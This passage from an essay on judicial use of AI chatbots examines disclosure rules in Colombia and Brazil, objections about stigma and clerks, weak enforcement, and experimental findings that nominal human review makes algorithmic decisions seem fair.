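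That explains who should write and enforce the rules for judges, but it doesn't justify weaker rules. If a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent and the judge can both catch it before it affects anyone, but if a judge relies on a case invented by a chatbot, the parties first see it in an order that is already in effect. So if disclosure helps people find errors, it should be more useful from judges than from lawyers.

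### What disclosure could achieve

Disclosure could help the parties most when the error lies in the judge's question to the chatbot, as when the judge in the bail example left out the claim of self-defence. A reviewing court that saw only the order might assume the judge had considered the claim and rejected it.

A record like Colombia's would also help courts trace errors. If Richeri had kept one honestly, the Esquel appeal judges could have answered most of their questions about how he had used a chatbot.

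A judge who knows that others will read her prompts may also write them more carefully. She might remove the word "cruelty" or add the defence's version. No experiment with judges appears to have tested this. In the flight simulator research, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors, so knowing that others will read their prompts may not make judges more careful either.

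### Objections and replies

The main objection to disclosure is that it exposes a judge's deliberations, including ideas she considered and rejected. Chubut's highest court relied on this argument and also held that a breach of its own AI directives does not void a judgment.

A judge could protect her deliberations by disclosing only the tool and the task, but "ChatGPT, to consider bail" would not reveal that she had called the attack cruel in her prompt. Courts could instead keep the full conversation under seal and let a reviewing court open it when a party gives specific grounds. The court would then have to keep the prompts in its log, which Brazil does not require. The parties would still need to know that she had used a chatbot on a disputed point, or they would have no reason to ask for the conversation.

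Under Brazil's rules, the national bar association can ask a committee to consider an audit when there are signs that an AI system has violated fundamental rights. But if a ruling doesn't mention AI, a defendant's lawyer may have nothing to report.

Stigma is a more practical concern. A judge who discloses careful use invites criticism that a judge who hides careless use avoids, so honest judges may give up a helpful tool while dishonest ones keep using it. Padilla's ruling drew attention around the world because he was open about using a chatbot. Routine disclosure would reduce this problem, since readers would stop treating each case as a scandal. Courts could also promise not to discipline judges for honest mistakes they report promptly. Brazil comes close to this because its committee's monitoring is not disciplinary, although the committee can refer problems to another body.

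Opponents also worry that a disclosure rule covering every use of AI could put the same notice on nearly every ruling, because AI features are now part of legal databases and word processors. In Río Negro's administrative courts, where AI assisted about 79% of rulings in the first half of 2026, a general label would hardly help a lawyer decide which rulings to examine.

A label that identifies the task AI was used for would be more useful than a general one. Suppose that judges use AI in 790 of 1,000 rulings, but use it for the facts or the legal reasons in only 100. Chatbot errors appear in 20 of the 790 rulings, including 15 of those 100. A lawyer who checks every ruling with a general AI label will find an error in about one in 40. If she checks only the rulings labeled as using AI for facts or legal reasons, she will find an error in about one in seven. These figures are invented, but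 they show why a court should not require the same notice for spelling corrections and for findings of fact.

Judges may ask why they should disclose a chatbot's help when they don't disclose what their clerks wrote. This is a fair objection to a rule that treats any outside help as suspect. But the parties already know that clerks exist, and clerks work under the court's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A clerk who reads the file can also tell the judge if her question leaves out, for example, a claim of self-defence. A chatbot given only her question can't point out the omission, so the exact wording of the question matters more.

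The clerk comparison weakens the argument for publishing every conversation. Nobody asks judges to record each remark they make to a clerk, and they sometimes use a chatbot in much the same way. The argument for disclosure is strongest when the chatbot summarises evidence the judge has not read, suggests an outcome or supplies reasons that appear in the ruling.

### Whether anyone enforces the rules

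The rules cover what judges should do in much more detail than how anyone will check whether they do it. Colombia's agreement assigns the council's digital unit to collect information about AI use and report on trends. It does not assign anyone to compare judges' disclosures with their rulings, set a penalty for omitting a disclosure, or specify whether a ruling remains valid if the judge broke the rules.

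Brazil has a more elaborate system of oversight. Its national committee can order audits and must publish the results in an annual report. Courts must notify the committee within 72 hours of discovering an incident that harms their services, which could include a ruling based on invented law. Only judges and court officials can vote on the committee, though representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak.

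These provisions are not evidence that audits happen or that judges comply. No public report shows that a judge was formally disciplined over the withdrawn and challenged orders from the United States and India, though the courts that issued them were not applying the Colombian, Brazilian or Kerala rules. Nearly 92% of respondents to the Colombian council's 2024 survey thought guidelines were necessary, but that support is a poor measure of compliance.

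Colombia could measure compliance fairly cheaply because it gave court staff access to Microsoft's Copilot in early 2025. The council could take a random sample of rulings that judges drafted with Copilot and count how many disclose it:

disclosure rate = rulings that disclose AI use / rulings in which the judge used AI

If usage records showed that judges had used Copilot for the reasoning in 400 sampled rulings and 60 of those rulings mentioned it, the disclosure rate would be 15%. The true rate would probably be lower, because judges who use private accounts would not appear in the records and may be the least likely to disclose. Researchers without access to usage records could do a rougher check by searching published rulings for the names of AI tools. They could count the rulings that mention AI but not all the rulings that used it, so they could not tell whether a low count meant that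 few judges use AI or that few disclose it.

### Why people find human review fair

Courts may be content with weak rules partly because the public seems to find a human reviewer reassuring. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions alone, an algorithm made others, and for the rest a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

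People consider a machine's decisions less fair than a human judge's. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Given the difference between groups, courts should be cautious about claiming that the public as a whole accepts the arrangement. However, Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated judges' use of AI as more legitimate and procedurally fair than White and Hispanic participants did. The two studies asked different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a single account of how Black Americans see judicial AI.

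Chen and colleagues' result weakens the argument from stigma. If people find a human who consults an algorithm about as fair as a human alone, judges may lose less public trust by disclosing AI use than they fear. But the participants were evaluating decisions in an experiment, and a man who has just been refused bail may react very differently when he learns that the judge consulted ChatGPT.

The result also shows why perceived fairness can't serve as evidence that review works. In the earlier example, one reviewer let through 45 wrong answers and the other let through five. Someone who knows only that a human reviewed the answers can't tell the two reviewers apart, and Chen and colleagues found that even people who knew the scrutiny was minimal no longer saw a fairness gap. Perceived fairness can therefore stay the same while the number of wrong answers that reach rulings rises ninefold.

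Green had warned that nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate, a risk Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". A court seeking public approval gets most of it by putting a judge's name on the decision, and gains little more by giving her time to read the file.

Perceived fairness still matters, since people may be more willing to obey courts they consider fair, and a person facing prison may reasonably want a human to take responsibility. But human oversight can reassure people even when the human does very little. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitration service in 2026. Its chief technology officer, quoted by Suttle, said the idea was "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. The experiments suggest that many people would find that fair, even if the reviewer never caught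 a mistake.
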